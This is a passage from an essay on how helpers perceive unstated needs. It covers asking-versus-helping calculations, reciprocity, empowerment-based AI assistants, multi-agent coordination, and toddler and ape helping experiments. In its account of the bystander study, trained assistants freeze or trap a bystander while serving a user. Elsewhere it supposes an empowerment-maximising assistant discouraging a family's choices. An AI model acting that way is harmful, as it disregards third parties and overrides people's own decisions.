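Asking is better than doing nothing when 6p − 0.5 is above 0, which is when p is above about 0.083. Helping at once is better than asking when 10p − 4 is greater than 6p − 0.5, or when p is above 0.875. So A should do nothing if p is below 0.083, ask if it is between 0.083 and 0.875, and help unasked if it is higher. Three values of p illustrate this:

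| p | Help unasked | Ask first | Do nothing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −3.5 | −0.2 | 0 | Do nothing |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0 | Ask first |
| 0.95 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0 | Help unasked |

Asking is best over almost four-fifths of the range because the loss from asking is so much smaller than the loss from wasted help. If the loss from asking were above 2.4, asking would never be the best choice, and A should help whenever p was above 0.4. The loss might be that large if B were hanging off a ledge and A had no time to talk. Asking would also be less valuable if B's answers were sometimes false.

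The calculation so far treats unneeded help as merely wasted. If it also did harm worth 6, as when A pushes B to the dock in the middle of an urgent delivery, the expected value of helping unasked would fall to 16p − 10. A should then ask unless p was above 0.95. Counting such harm lets the rule account for overhelp, and perhaps for paternalism, although someone who thinks that people have a right to decide for themselves may refuse to weigh violations of that right against benefits.

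Overconfidence is another reason to ask more often than the rule seems to imply. Suppose A puts p at 0.95 when robots that look like B need help only 60% of the time. A will help without asking and gain 2 on average, whereas asking would have gained 3.1. The couples in Eyal and colleagues' last experiment thought they had answered more than twice as many questions correctly as they had, so errors of this size are plausible for people. Language models can also fail to ask when they should.

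### What an agent must know in order to ask

Defenders of the perception condition can reply that even the decision to ask seems to require some perception, because the rule requires A to have a value for p before anyone has spoken. Suppose p is 0.05 for a robot moving at normal speed and 0.5 for one moving at half speed. A should ask only the slow robots, and it has to look at the robots to know which ones are slow. If A asked nine robots moving at normal speed, it would lose an average of 0.2 per question, or 1.8 in total.

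This reply is largely right, but A might need to perceive very little. If one robot in five has a low battery after six hours of driving, A could put p at 0.2 and ask every robot at that point, relying on a fact about robots in general without detecting anything about B. A timetable like this works for needs that arise regularly, such as charging, but not for a jammed axle. Even where A does have to look, it needs much less evidence to ask than to help. The evidence only has to raise p above 0.083, so A can respond to faint signs that would not justify taking B's bin.

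B could also speak first, so that A doesn't have to ask. If B reports every real need, and each report reduces their combined gain by 0.5, the two together gain 5.5p on average. For any p between 0 and 1, that is more than the 6p − 0.5 they gain if A asks, because B sends a message only when there is a need to report. A no longer needs a value for p, and can take B's silence to mean that B needs nothing.

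But B then has to know that it needs help, and whom to tell. *Strategic Social Planning* (Miceli and Cesta, 1993) describes what an agent must work out before making a request. In its example, John wants to send an e-mail, but the server is down and he can't reset it. He has to find a colleague who can, such as Carol, and judge whether she is willing. She may be about to reset the server for her own purposes, in which case he can wait. It may be her job, or she may be inclined to help him anyway. Failing that, he could offer her something in return, such as a translation into ancient Greek, if he knows that she needs one and can't do it herself. John has to understand a lot about Carol's abilities and goals, so the work of understanding others has partly moved from the helper to the person who asks.

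John may also not ask for help because he wants to show how capable he is. Miceli and Cesta call Carol benevolent towards John, with regard to a particular goal, if believing that he has the goal leads her to adopt it too. Their definition does not require her to learn of the goal from him. If John is too proud to ask, Carol will have to find out some other way, perhaps by seeing him try repeatedly to send the same message.

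## The case that cooperation needs no model of other minds

Carol might also reset the server every evening. John's message would then go out without his asking and without her noticing that he was stuck. People who hold the third position think much cooperation works like this. Agents follow goals or rules that leave others better off, and nobody has to perceive a need or state one. How much cooperation can work this way depends on what such agents do when a partner has a particular need.

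### A shared goal and feedback

A thermostat turns on the heating when a room is colder than its setting. If two heaters in the same room have thermostats set to 20 degrees, both help heat it. If one breaks, the room cools and the other runs for longer, although it has no information about the broken heater. Perceptual control theory models agents as layers of feedback loops like these, and treats a shared setting as a shared intention.

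In *Local Minima Drive Communications in Cooperative Interaction*, the computer scientist Roger Moore gives three assumptions under which agents can complete a joint task in this way without communicating:

1. each agent can observe the goal;
2. their combined actions are enough to complete the task; and
3. there are no local minima on the way.

A local minimum is a position from which no small move gets closer to the goal, even though a longer detour would reach it.

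Moore simulated two agents steering a vehicle towards a target. One controlled the vehicle's horizontal position and the other its vertical position, and each could see the target only along its own axis. If nothing was in the way, each agent reduced its own distance to the target and the vehicle arrived. But sometimes the horizontal agent was already aligned with the target while the vertical agent was stuck against a barrier. The vehicle could get round the barrier only if the horizontal agent moved out of alignment for a while, and nothing in its feedback loop would make it do that.

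Some versions of the agents could signal that they were stuck, and an agent that had arrived would then back off. With three randomly placed barriers, agents that never communicated failed to reach the target within 30 seconds in 769 of 1,000 runs. The best combination of signals reduced this to 284. Moore estimates that about 23% of the layouts were solvable without cooperation and another 49% with it, while up to 28% were impossible. Agents that signalled only when their path was clear did worse than agents that never communicated, failing 854 times.

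A message that an agent is stuck is a stated need. The horizontal agent could instead watch for trouble, but Moore points out that it would have to watch constantly. He suggests that well-timed signals may amount to a primitive theory of mind, because one agent has to appreciate the other's situation. That seems to overstate what signals require, since an agent can follow a fixed rule for backing off without any idea of what the other believes. Even so, information about the other's trouble has to reach the helper, and random movement is a poor substitute. With two fixed barriers, agents that moved randomly when they could not see the target failed in 64% of runs without signals, but in only 0.6% when they also used every signal.

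### Returning favours

Agents with different goals can still benefit each other by returning favours. Suppose two agents repeatedly choose whether to help each other, and helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3. Each gains 2 per round if both help and 0 if neither does. In any single round, though, each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, which makes this a version of the prisoner's dilemma.

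An agent that plays tit-for-tat helps in the first round and then copies whatever its partner did in the previous one. A partner that always refuses gains 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. A partner that always helps gains 2 in every round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − w), where w is the probability of another round. This total is more than 3 whenever w is above 1/3. Tit-for-tat can therefore make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish partner, and the agent playing it needs to remember only that partner's last action.

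Other reciprocity rules require more or less memory. *Rats show direct reciprocity when interacting with multiple partners* compares direct reciprocity (help someone who has helped you) with generalized reciprocity (help anyone if someone has helped you) and indirect reciprocity (help someone who has helped somebody else). An animal can follow the generalized rule without recognising individuals, but to follow the indirect rule it must know how others have treated third parties.

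Some researchers have suggested that only humans have the abilities that reciprocity requires. *Cognitive and Motivational Requirements for the Emergence of Cooperation* (Viana, Gordo and colleagues, 2010) lists these as telling quantities apart, remembering, and controlling the preference for immediate rewards. It notes that most animals tested in prisoner's dilemmas ended up refusing to cooperate. However, in *Impulsiveness does not prevent cooperation from emerging but reduces its occurrence*, Chia and Dubois (2017) found high levels of cooperation in pairs of self-controlled zebra finches. The birds used generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes forgives a refusal. In *Reciprocity*, Schweinfurth and Call (2019) reviewed research on Norway rats, vampire bats and capuchin monkeys and concluded that they reciprocate in ways that have very different psychological demands.

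These rules determine whether to help, but not how. The prisoner's dilemma has only one way to help, so the players never have to work out what the other lacks. If B helped A yesterday by taking its bin, then under tit-for-tat A should help B today, but A still doesn't know whether B has a flat battery or a jammed axle. The rule can also fail B when B most needs help. If B couldn't return a favour because its battery was flat, A would treat this as a refusal and stop helping. Generous tit-for-tat limits the damage, but it doesn't distinguish a partner that can't help from one that won't. Making that distinction requires a judgement about the partner, like those made by the Bayesian Reciprocator, an artificial agent that competes with such rules.

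### Widening another agent's options

A helper that does not know what another agent wants could do things that are useful for almost any goal, such as keeping an aisle clear. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed training assistants to increase a person's ability to control the environment, because a person's goal is hard to infer when there are many possibilities.

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained a helper to increase the choice available to another agent, the leader, without knowing the leader's goal. Their simplest measure of choice counts the states that the leader can reach within n steps. Another, called entropic choice, also considers how likely the leader is to end up in each state:

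C(s<sub>t</sub>) = −Σ p(s) log<sub>2</sub> p(s),

where p(s) is the probability that the leader will be in state s after n steps. If B is equally likely to end up in any of four aisles, its choice is 2 bits. If A parks where it blocks two of them, B's choice falls to 1 bit. The helper learns to maximise the sum of γ<sup>t</sup>C(s<sub>t</sub>) over time, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future choice matters.

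The argument for this objective is that agents with many different goals benefit from being able to reach more states. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this for optimal agents under certain conditions. Their result holds for most goals, so it does not guarantee that more choice will help a particular leader.

In one test, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that opened a door. In another, the door was always open and the apple lay in a dead end. Helpers that looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future opened the door and stayed out of the leader's way. But some helpers that looked only a short way ahead stood at the entrance to the dead end and kept the leader from its apple, because the leader would have had few options inside. When Franzmeyer and colleagues tried Du's method, the helper opened the door only with a horizon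 of three steps, and with that horizon it also blocked the dead end.

They then tried a foraging game in which two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. Helpers trained to increase the leader's choice did about as well as helpers rewarded for the leader's apples. In a game of tag, three helpers trained the same way protected the leader from pursuers better than helpers that received the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this was because choice gave the helpers feedback at every step, whereas the leader's large penalty came only when a pursuer caught it.

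The measure of choice in these two games was the uncertainty of the leader's next action, calculated directly from the leader's policy (the rule that gives the probability of each action). The helpers did not know the leader's goal, but their training relied on the leader's exact action probabilities. A determined agent can also score as low on this measure as a confined one. If B has four open exits but takes the same one 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, its choice is only about 0.24 bits.

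### Assistance through empowerment

Empowerment is a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. More exactly, it is the maximum mutual information between the agent's actions and later states, or how many bits the actions could carry about the states that follow. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, used effective empowerment, which measures the influence a person has when behaving as they actually do. They tested assistants in Overcooked, a cooking game for two players, with a simulated human that had learned to imitate a player. The assistants earned these average scores:

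| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the human's reward | Du's method | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

Effective empowerment did best in every kitchen, but the method that inferred rewards did little or no better than random actions. The comparison therefore shows only that this method worked badly, not that knowing people's goals is of little use. The assistant also has to observe the human's actions, and no real people took part.

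Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a minimum for the average reward a person receives. The proof assumes that every state is reachable and that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all of them, but real people care about some outcomes far more than others. They may even want something that narrows their options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and so has fewer choices about where to go on holiday. An assistant that maximised the family's options might discourage them from having the child.

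*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that maximising a person's empowerment can leave them unable to achieve anything they want. In its example, a person has one of four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and a robot decides which of two sets of controls will work. The first set is a board of seven switches unrelated to any of the goals. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. The second set lets the person reach any of the goals but allows only 13 possible histories (reaching one of four goals at one of three steps, or reaching none), or about 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised empowerment would therefore choose the useless switches.

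Effective empowerment would avoid this mistake if the person ignored the switches, since switches that nobody flips have no effect. But it has a related weakness. Suppose a lift takes people who press 3 to floor 5 and people who press 5 to floor 3. The buttons determine where people end up as reliably as in a working lift, but nobody reaches the right floor. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that a measure can't distinguish the two lifts if it ignores which outcome belongs to which goal.

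*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) also applied empowerment to language models. It trained coding assistants to complete predictable text and then stop, leaving the programmer to make the next real decision. Another language model stood in for a human programmer, and its attempts at programming problems served as the training texts. From a random point in each text, the untrained assistant estimated how likely the continuation was, and the method kept the longest stretch whose overall probability stayed above a threshold. In a study with 18 people, 78% said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more than an untrained one limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion. They accepted 8.08% of the trained assistant's suggestions and 6.18% of the other's. The trained assistant also made fewer and shorter suggestions, which fits the aim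 of leaving decisions to the programmer. However, all the tasks were competitive programming problems.

The method does not involve working out what program the person is trying to write, but it does require predicting what they will type. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes a robot that forms no beliefs about people's actual goals but has a model of how they would behave under each of many possible goals. An assistant can therefore work without knowing someone's goal and still rely on a detailed model of that person.

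### Harm to bystanders

Giving one person more options can leave another with fewer. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, an assistant and a bystander in small grids with movable boxes. They trained the assistant either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer and serve the user's goal. They counted a bystander as disempowered if its actions had less influence than they would with an assistant that acted randomly. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which this happened.

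| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts, the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal or left the bystander trapped in a corner. Assistants that inferred the user's goal often froze the bystander, perhaps because its movements interfered with the user. Those that maximised empowerment had less reason to freeze it, because they calculated the user's options assuming that the bystander would move randomly.

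Both assistants ignored the bystander's interests, and the one that modelled the user's goal did more harm when it could freeze people, so the harm to bystanders is no argument for inferring goals instead of maximising empowerment. Yang and colleagues also added the bystander's empowerment to the objective. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of 106 layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned less reward as a result.

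### Training in many environments

An agent can also learn to work with strangers by practising in many environments. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents learn from rewards in a shared environment. Zero-shot coordination is cooperation with a partner one has never trained with. Agents that train only with copies of themselves are often bad at it. Suppose a red agent and a blue agent earn a reward by standing on different green squares, one above them and one below. One pair may learn that red goes up and blue goes down, while another learns the reverse. If red from the first pair meets blue from the second, both go up and earn no reward.

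Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained agents on this game with the squares and starting positions in different places each time. They still practised only with copies of themselves. With new partners, on a layout they had not trained on, the agents earned 0.931 of the maximum reward, compared with 0.955 for an ideal partner. A fixed habit such as going up stops working when the squares move, so varied layouts may lead agents to respond to where things are, including their partner.

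Jha and colleagues then generated a vast range of Overcooked kitchens and compared their agents with E3T, a method with a network that predicts a partner's actions. Each E3T agent trained in one kitchen and scored nothing in 100 new ones, while the broadly trained agents did well. But agents trained in one kitchen with a varied set of partners also scored nothing, so E3T probably failed because of its narrow training rather than its partner model.

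In a study with 80 people, E3T scored highest in the two kitchens tested, where it had trained and the broadly trained agents had not. Participants still preferred working with the broadly trained agents, which collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that these agents had learned a general norm of keeping out of the way.

An agent can learn to keep out of a partner's way without learning to notice that the partner is stuck. *Certifying cooperation* (Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts, 2026) points out that the kitchen generator accepts any layout the players can solve, even if one of them could do it alone. In the game the paper studies, lasers kill agents of the wrong colour, but an agent of the right colour can block a beam so that others can pass. Blocking a beam earns no direct reward. When the agents could reach the exits without such help, training on 500 layouts instead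 of one greatly improved their results in new layouts, and every agent got out in up to 78.8% of attempts. When they needed help, every agent got out in at most 0.4% of attempts. Other algorithms or far more layouts might do better, but an agent's success at sharing a space with strangers is weak evidence that it can help them.

### Mutual benefit and particular needs

These mechanisms explain mutual benefit much better than they explain help with a particular need. Two heaters warm a room, finches return favours and cooks avoid collisions because each agent's own goal, rule or reward leads it to do so. Like the traders who exchange grain for tools, none of them has to work out what else the other lacks.

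Increasing another agent's options comes closest to helping with its particular needs. If robot A tries to increase robot B's options, it may leave the charging dock free, because B can reach more of the warehouse with a full battery. A can do this without representing B's goal, but it must measure how far B can travel on its remaining charge. If A learns that B can reach only three of twenty aisles and acts to change this, it has detected a need that B never stated. A would then satisfy the perception condition, although by calculating what B can do rather than what B wants.

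A would still miss needs that have little to do with options. If B can reach every aisle but is carrying the wrong bin, clearing another aisle won't help. A has to know which bin B was supposed to take and where, or B has to ask.

### Models that nobody designed

Even an agent without an explicit partner model may have learned one. To do well with strangers, an agent may need to predict what they will do next, and its network could learn to do so in training without being designed to. An agent that practises with copies of itself has a simple way to make these predictions, because it can assume its partner will do what it would do in the partner's place.

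Researchers cannot tell from good scores alone whether an agent has learned a model of its partner. In the game with two green squares, an agent could follow the rule "go to the square that the other is further from". It would then adapt to different partners without predicting what they will do. Researchers could look for a model by checking whether a partner's next move can be read from activity in the agent's network, and whether altering that activity changes how the agent responds. The first check alone would not be enough, because a network can contain information that it never uses.

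A model that predicts movements would also be much simpler than full theory of mind. Players in the game with green squares always see everything, so no partner is ever wrong about where the squares are, and an agent gains nothing by representing false beliefs. In a harder test, a square would move while only the agent was looking. An agent that only reacted to movements would wait for its partner to set off towards the old position, whereas one that represented beliefs could adjust before its partner moved.

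## What children and apes do when no one asks for help

Toddlers and apes cooperate with little or no language, so their behavior is a useful test of the first two positions. If their cooperation depends on others stating their needs, they should help mainly when asked, but if it depends on perceiving unstated needs, they should also help when no one asks.

### An adult in difficulty

Warneken and Tomasello published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2006. An adult did everyday tasks in front of 24 children aged 18 months and ran into trouble. For example, he dropped a marker and could not reach it, or came to a closed cabinet with his arms full. The children often picked up the marker or opened the doors within seconds, without a direct request. In the control versions, he did not need help. When he had thrown the object down on purpose, the children left it there.

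Three young chimpanzees also took part. They handed over objects a human was reaching for, but did not reliably help with other problems. *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species*, a review, suggests they may have understood less of what the human was trying to do.

An outstretched arm makes a goal unusually easy to see. But when an adult reaches towards two objects at once, a helper has to infer which one she wants. Two-year-olds hand over the one that fits what she was doing before. Hobbs and Spelke (2015) tested children aged 14 and 24 months and found "striking limits" to the younger group's understanding of helping.

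An adult who reaches for a marker in front of a child may simply be trying to get it, but the child may take the reach as a request. The 2006 experiment therefore does not show how much toddlers can help without any message.

### How explicit the adult has to be

Svetlova, Nichols and Brownell (2010), in *Toddlers' Prosocial Behavior*, examined how much an adult had to communicate before a child helped. The 65 children were 18 or 30 months old. Each saw an adult who needed an object that the child could bring her. The adult gradually made her need clearer. At first she showed it only in her face, posture and voice. She then named the problem, said that she needed something, named the object, looked and reached towards it, and finally asked the child to bring it.

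The children could give three kinds of help. In the instrumental tasks, the adult could not finish an action. She dropped a clothespin while hanging up cloths, or ran out of wrappers while wrapping toys. In the empathic tasks, she was in an unpleasant state. For example, she was cold and her blanket was out of reach, or she was frustrated because her hair was hanging in her eyes and she had no clip. She had already shown the child what the blanket and the clip did for her. To give the third kind of help, which Svetlova and colleagues call altruistic, the child had to give up something of his or her own.

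Both 18-month-olds and 30-month-olds helped readily in the instrumental tasks. The 18-month-olds found the empathic tasks harder and needed the adult to communicate more before they helped, while the 30-month-olds could respond to subtler signs of how she felt. Children of both ages found helping hardest when it required a sacrifice from them.

The younger children could thus detect an unfinished action much more easily than a feeling, which fits Dunfield's view that different kinds of need require different skills. But the number of steps a child waited depends on more than perception, since a child who gives up her own blanket only when asked may have known from the start that the adult was cold.

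*Individual differences in toddlers' social understanding and prosocial behavior* (Gross, Drummond and colleagues, 2015) combined five studies, including Svetlova's, with 325 children between 18 and 30 months old. Parents reported how well their child understood themselves as a separate person and which emotion words the child used. Children with higher scores helped more in empathic tasks but not in instrumental ones. The emotion-word list partly measures vocabulary, so social understanding alone may not explain the link.

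### Accidents that the adult has not noticed

In Svetlova's tasks, the adult always showed some sign of trouble. Warneken (2013) removed these signs in *Young children proactively remedy unnoticed accidents* by having the adult lose an object without noticing. Although the children were busy with a task of their own, they helped significantly more often than in a control condition where the adult dropped the object on purpose. Such help became more common between 21 and 31 months of age.

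That comparison has a weakness, because an adult who drops something on purpose behaves differently from one who has an accident. In a second experiment with two-year-olds, the adult did not notice the accident in either condition. Only her earlier responses showed the children whether she would want the object back, and they again helped more when she needed it. In one such accident, cans rolled off a table and children returned them to a person who had not seen them fall (Warneken, 2015).

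Hepach, Haberl and colleagues (2016), in *Toddlers Help Anonymously*, went further by taking the adult out of the room. In their second study, 48 children aged 18 months watched an adult arrange toys on a table, such as three cows and a sheep in a field. She picked up the last animal and showed where she meant to put it, but then a colleague called her away, and she left it on the edge of the table. The colleague then pulled a transparent string from outside the room, and the animal fell to the floor.

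When the adult left the room, 12 of 16 children (75%) put the toy back. When she stayed but faced away, 10 of 16 did (63%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the control condition, the adult said before leaving that she was not going to put the last toy in the field, and only 4 of 16 children (25%) put it back. That was statistically significantly fewer than in the first group (p = 0.012), but not significantly fewer than in the second (p = 0.073).

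These children helped someone who could not have asked, because she did not know she had a problem. But she had told them her goal, and they combined this with an accident they saw, so communication contributed to their help even though nobody stated the need. This may be why they succeeded at 18 months, while in Warneken's experiment such help was still becoming more common well after that age.

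Infants can also help by telling someone about a problem. In Knudsen and Liszkowski (2013), *One-year-olds warn others about negative action outcomes*, 84 infants aged 12 or 18 months pointed out an unpleasant object hidden in an adult's way. They pointed significantly less often when the object was a nice one, or when the adult had seen someone put it there. The second control is particularly informative because the unpleasant object was still in the way, but the adult did not need the warning.

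### Why toddlers help

Psychologists disagree about why toddlers do these things. Some of their explanations are about motives and still assume that toddlers perceive needs, since a child who helps for the sake of company has to notice that something is wrong. But if toddlers only like things to be tidy, they could pick up a toy cow without perceiving anyone's need.

Most children left the toy cow on the floor when the adult did not want it on the table. A child who only wanted things tidy should have picked it up whatever the adult intended, so this is evidence against the possibility, mentioned in Hepach (2017), that toddlers just "tie up loose ends". The control is imperfect because the adult also shook her head and said "No, no", which may have discouraged some children from touching the toy. Warneken's experiments, which used different controls, support the same conclusion.

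Hepach also mentions that toddlers may help because their goals align with those of others. A child who watches an adult fill a field with animals may come to want the field full too, and replace the cow for her own satisfaction. The control condition cannot rule this out, because the adult's change of plan would also have changed the goal the child had adopted. A child who helped for this reason would still be sensitive to the adult's goal, but she might stop if she lost interest in the game.

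Another explanation is that toddlers help because they enjoy social contact. Dahl and Paulus, in *From Interest to Obligation*, argue that infants first help out of an interest in social interaction and that altruism develops gradually, in four phases. The first study by Hepach and colleagues, of 144 children aged 18 months, bears on this. A ball rolled through an apparatus to the child's side, and the child could return it by lifting a handle. For half the children this was a game, and for the other half the adult had accidentally dropped the ball and was trying to get it back. The table gives the share of children who returned the ball at least once in the first two trials.

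| The adult | Game | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| In view, making eye contact | 71% | 42% |
| In view, ignoring the child | 58% | 38% |
| Hidden behind a curtain | 38% | 38% |

Children played less when they had less contact with the adult, but helped about equally often in all three cases. Hepach and colleagues conclude that the children were not helping for recognition. However, children also returned the ball 38% of the time to a hidden adult who was only playing, so much of the "helping" in this study may just have been lifting a handle. The second study is better evidence, because help was three times as common when the absent adult needed it. But a parent was in the room during that study, facing away from the child.

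Children's pupils, which widen with arousal, also provide evidence against the idea that children help to get credit. Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello found in 2012 that children's arousal was similar whether they helped a person themselves or watched someone else do it, but different when nobody helped. A child who wanted to take part or earn thanks should care who helps. The result does not rule out that children help because they like order, since someone else can tidy up as well as they can.

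Children may also learn helping as a routine at home. *Early social-cognitive development as a dynamic developmental system* reviews evidence that caregivers' encouragement and praise early in the second year are linked to how much infants help, both at the time and later. Gross and colleagues found that toddlers whose parents encouraged helpful behaviour more gave more instrumental help in the laboratory.

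Toddlers do not seem to help for immediate rewards, which is the usual reply to the suggestion that they help for praise. Warneken and Tomasello (2013) found that a parent's presence and encouragement made no difference to helping, and earlier work had shown that material rewards could even reduce it. But these experiments test only what motivates children on the day. Praise in the preceding months may still have played a part, since people often keep up a habit long after anyone has stopped rewarding it.

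Studies in other countries add limited evidence. According to *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, infants in Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru helped experimenters without a request and helped little in control conditions, although overall rates varied. In *Evidence for proactive and reactive helping in two- to five-year-olds*, Aime, Broesch and colleagues tested 19 children in rural villages in Vanuatu, who helped more when the experimenter had made her intentions clear. Parents in all these places may encourage their children to be useful, so similar results do not prove that helping is innate. Even if children learn to help, their helping depends on what the other person is trying to do.

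### What toddlers have to understand

A helper who returns a can that another person hasn't noticed must have some understanding of what that person is doing with the cans. In *Pro-social cognition*, Roessler and Perner (2015) argue that this understanding need not include the person's beliefs or desires. Suppose Max takes an umbrella. An adult might say that he wants to stay dry and believes the umbrella will keep him dry. They think a toddler could make sense of his action more simply, because getting wet is unpleasant and an umbrella prevents it. These are facts about Max's situation, and the toddler can understand them without considering what he believes or wants.

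This account also tries to explain why toddlers help. If getting wet is bad for Max, he has a reason to take an umbrella, and anyone who values Max has a reason to hand him one. Understanding his action and wanting to help would then be closely connected. If this is right, toddlers can perceive many unstated everyday needs before they have a full theory of mind. They would have more trouble when the need depends on a mistake, as when Max leaves his umbrella behind because he wrongly believes the rain has stopped.

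### Chimpanzees with the wrong tools

*Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* (2007) compared 36 chimpanzees with 36 children aged 18 months. An unfamiliar human either reached for an object or did not, and either offered a reward for it or did not. Both species helped by handing over the object, but the chimpanzees needed more communication from the human than the children did.

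Yamamoto, Humle and Tanaka (2009), in *Chimpanzees Help Each Other upon Request*, placed pairs of chimpanzees in neighbouring booths with transparent walls. One chimpanzee needed a straw to drink juice through a small hole, and the other needed a stick to pull in a juice container. Each had the tool that the other needed and could pass it through an opening about a metre above the floor. Three of the six pairs were mothers with their seven-year-old offspring, and the other three were unrelated adult females. Each animal had 24 trials with the wrong tool and, as a control, eight with the right one.

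The chimpanzees passed a tool in 59% of the trials in which they had the wrong ones, and only once in the control trials. Of the 170 transfers, 74.7% followed a request, usually an arm poked through the opening. Another 14.7% came without a request, and in the remaining 10.6% the partner took the tool. Chimpanzees that requested a tool got it in 81.8% of trials, compared with 23.2% for those that did not.

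Chimpanzees with a stick watched their partner reach in vain for juice in 47 trials, and handed the stick over unasked in 7 of them (14.9%). Overall, they gave unasked in 25 of 288 opportunities (8.7%). Watching a partner struggle may therefore have had some effect, though seven cases are too few to establish one. Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that watching made no difference, but they compare the 14.9% of trials with the 14.7% of all transfers that were unasked.

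In the unrelated pairs, subordinate females gave up a tool in 50% of trials and dominant females in 16.7%. Subordinates may have complied partly because refusing a dominant animal is risky. The dominant females made all 12 of their transfers without being asked, and their partners seldom made requests.

In a second experiment, one member of each mother–offspring pair was the giver in all 24 trials, so the other could not return the favour. The givers still handed over tools in 90.3% of trials, mostly on request. Unlike an agent playing tit-for-tat, they did not stop when they got nothing back.

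In a 2012 follow-up, Yamamoto's group let the helper choose from seven objects, only one of which suited the partner's task. Helpers that could see into the other booth usually picked the right one. When a panel blocked their view, they still responded when a partner reached an arm through the opening, but they could no longer choose correctly because the gesture didn't show whether the partner wanted a stick or a straw.

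These results partly support the view that needs should be stated. Requests prompted most of the help, and they worked very well between mothers and offspring. However, the requests were so vague that the helper also had to look at the partner's situation. If the chimpanzees had had a word for "stick", the helper might not have needed to look.

In the follow-up, chimpanzees selected a stick for a partner who needed one, so they understood quite a lot about the partner's goal. This counts against the 2009 suggestion by Yamamoto and colleagues that chimpanzees seldom help unasked because they understand others' desires poorly. A chimpanzee may still not recognise that its partner needs help until the partner reaches through the opening. Or it may recognise the need but have no inclination to help, as sometimes happens with adults in bystander experiments. On Roessler and Perner's account, it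 may not value its partner enough to adopt the partner's reasons as its own. These experiments do not show which explanation is right, because each predicts that the chimpanzee will keep the stick until its partner asks.

Some researchers doubt that chimpanzees help at all. Tennie and colleagues argued that positive results could be a by-product of how experimenters run the tests, for example if chimpanzees' earlier experience carries over into them. In *Chimpanzee helping is real, not a byproduct*, Melis, Engelmann and Warneken (2018) questioned whether the chimpanzees in Tennie's own experiment understood the apparatus. Jensen, Tennie and Call (2018) maintained in *Reply to ‘Chimpanzee helping is real, not a byproduct’* that current evidence does not clearly support the claim that chimpanzees help.

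Nolte and Call (2021), in *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos*, found that only one chimpanzee shared tools, a mother who twice gave one to her daughter. The chimpanzees did not share even when passing the right tool was the only way for the helper to earn a reward, so indifference to the partner cannot fully explain the result. Female bonobos sometimes passed tools to each other without any benefit to the giver, and transfers were more likely when the receiver reached.

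### Bonobos with an ignorant partner

Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested whether apes notice that someone lacks information. A bonobo watched one experimenter hide food under one of three cups. A second experimenter, the bonobo's partner, sat behind a barrier that either blocked his view or had a window. After the first experimenter removed the barrier, the partner looked over the cups for ten seconds and said "Hmm, where is the" followed by the name of the food. If he found the food, the bonobo got to eat it.

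Three male bonobos, Nyota, Kanzi and Teco, each had 24 trials with an ignorant partner and 24 with a knowledgeable one. They pointed sooner and more often for the ignorant partner, with odds of pointing about 3.4 times as high (95% confidence interval about 1.5 to 8.3). In a further test, Nyota pointed more for an ignorant partner than when nobody was there, which suggests that he was not just reaching for the food.

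The partner said the same thing whether or not he knew where the food was, so the bonobos could judge whether he needed information only by what he had been able to see. They did better than an agent that responds only to stated needs, which would have acted the same way in both cases. But they were pointing to their own meal, and the experiment did not test whether they would have told him about something that only he wanted.

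Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, gives a simpler explanation. During familiarisation, the bonobos had learned that a human who saw the food being hidden would find it without their help. When the barrier was opaque, a partner who received no help would find the food only one time in three, so pointing made a reward more likely. A bonobo could have learned from these rewards when to point, without thinking about what the partner knew. Townrow and Krupenye found no evidence of learning during the test, but the bonobos could still have formed habits during familiarisation or over years of living with humans.

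Tauzin also reports that in unfamiliar tasks, human infants adjusted their pointing to give an ignorant partner more relevant information, while apes did not. Another limitation of the bonobo study is its sample of three. Catherine Crockford, a researcher not involved in the study, told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of the three showed the effect.

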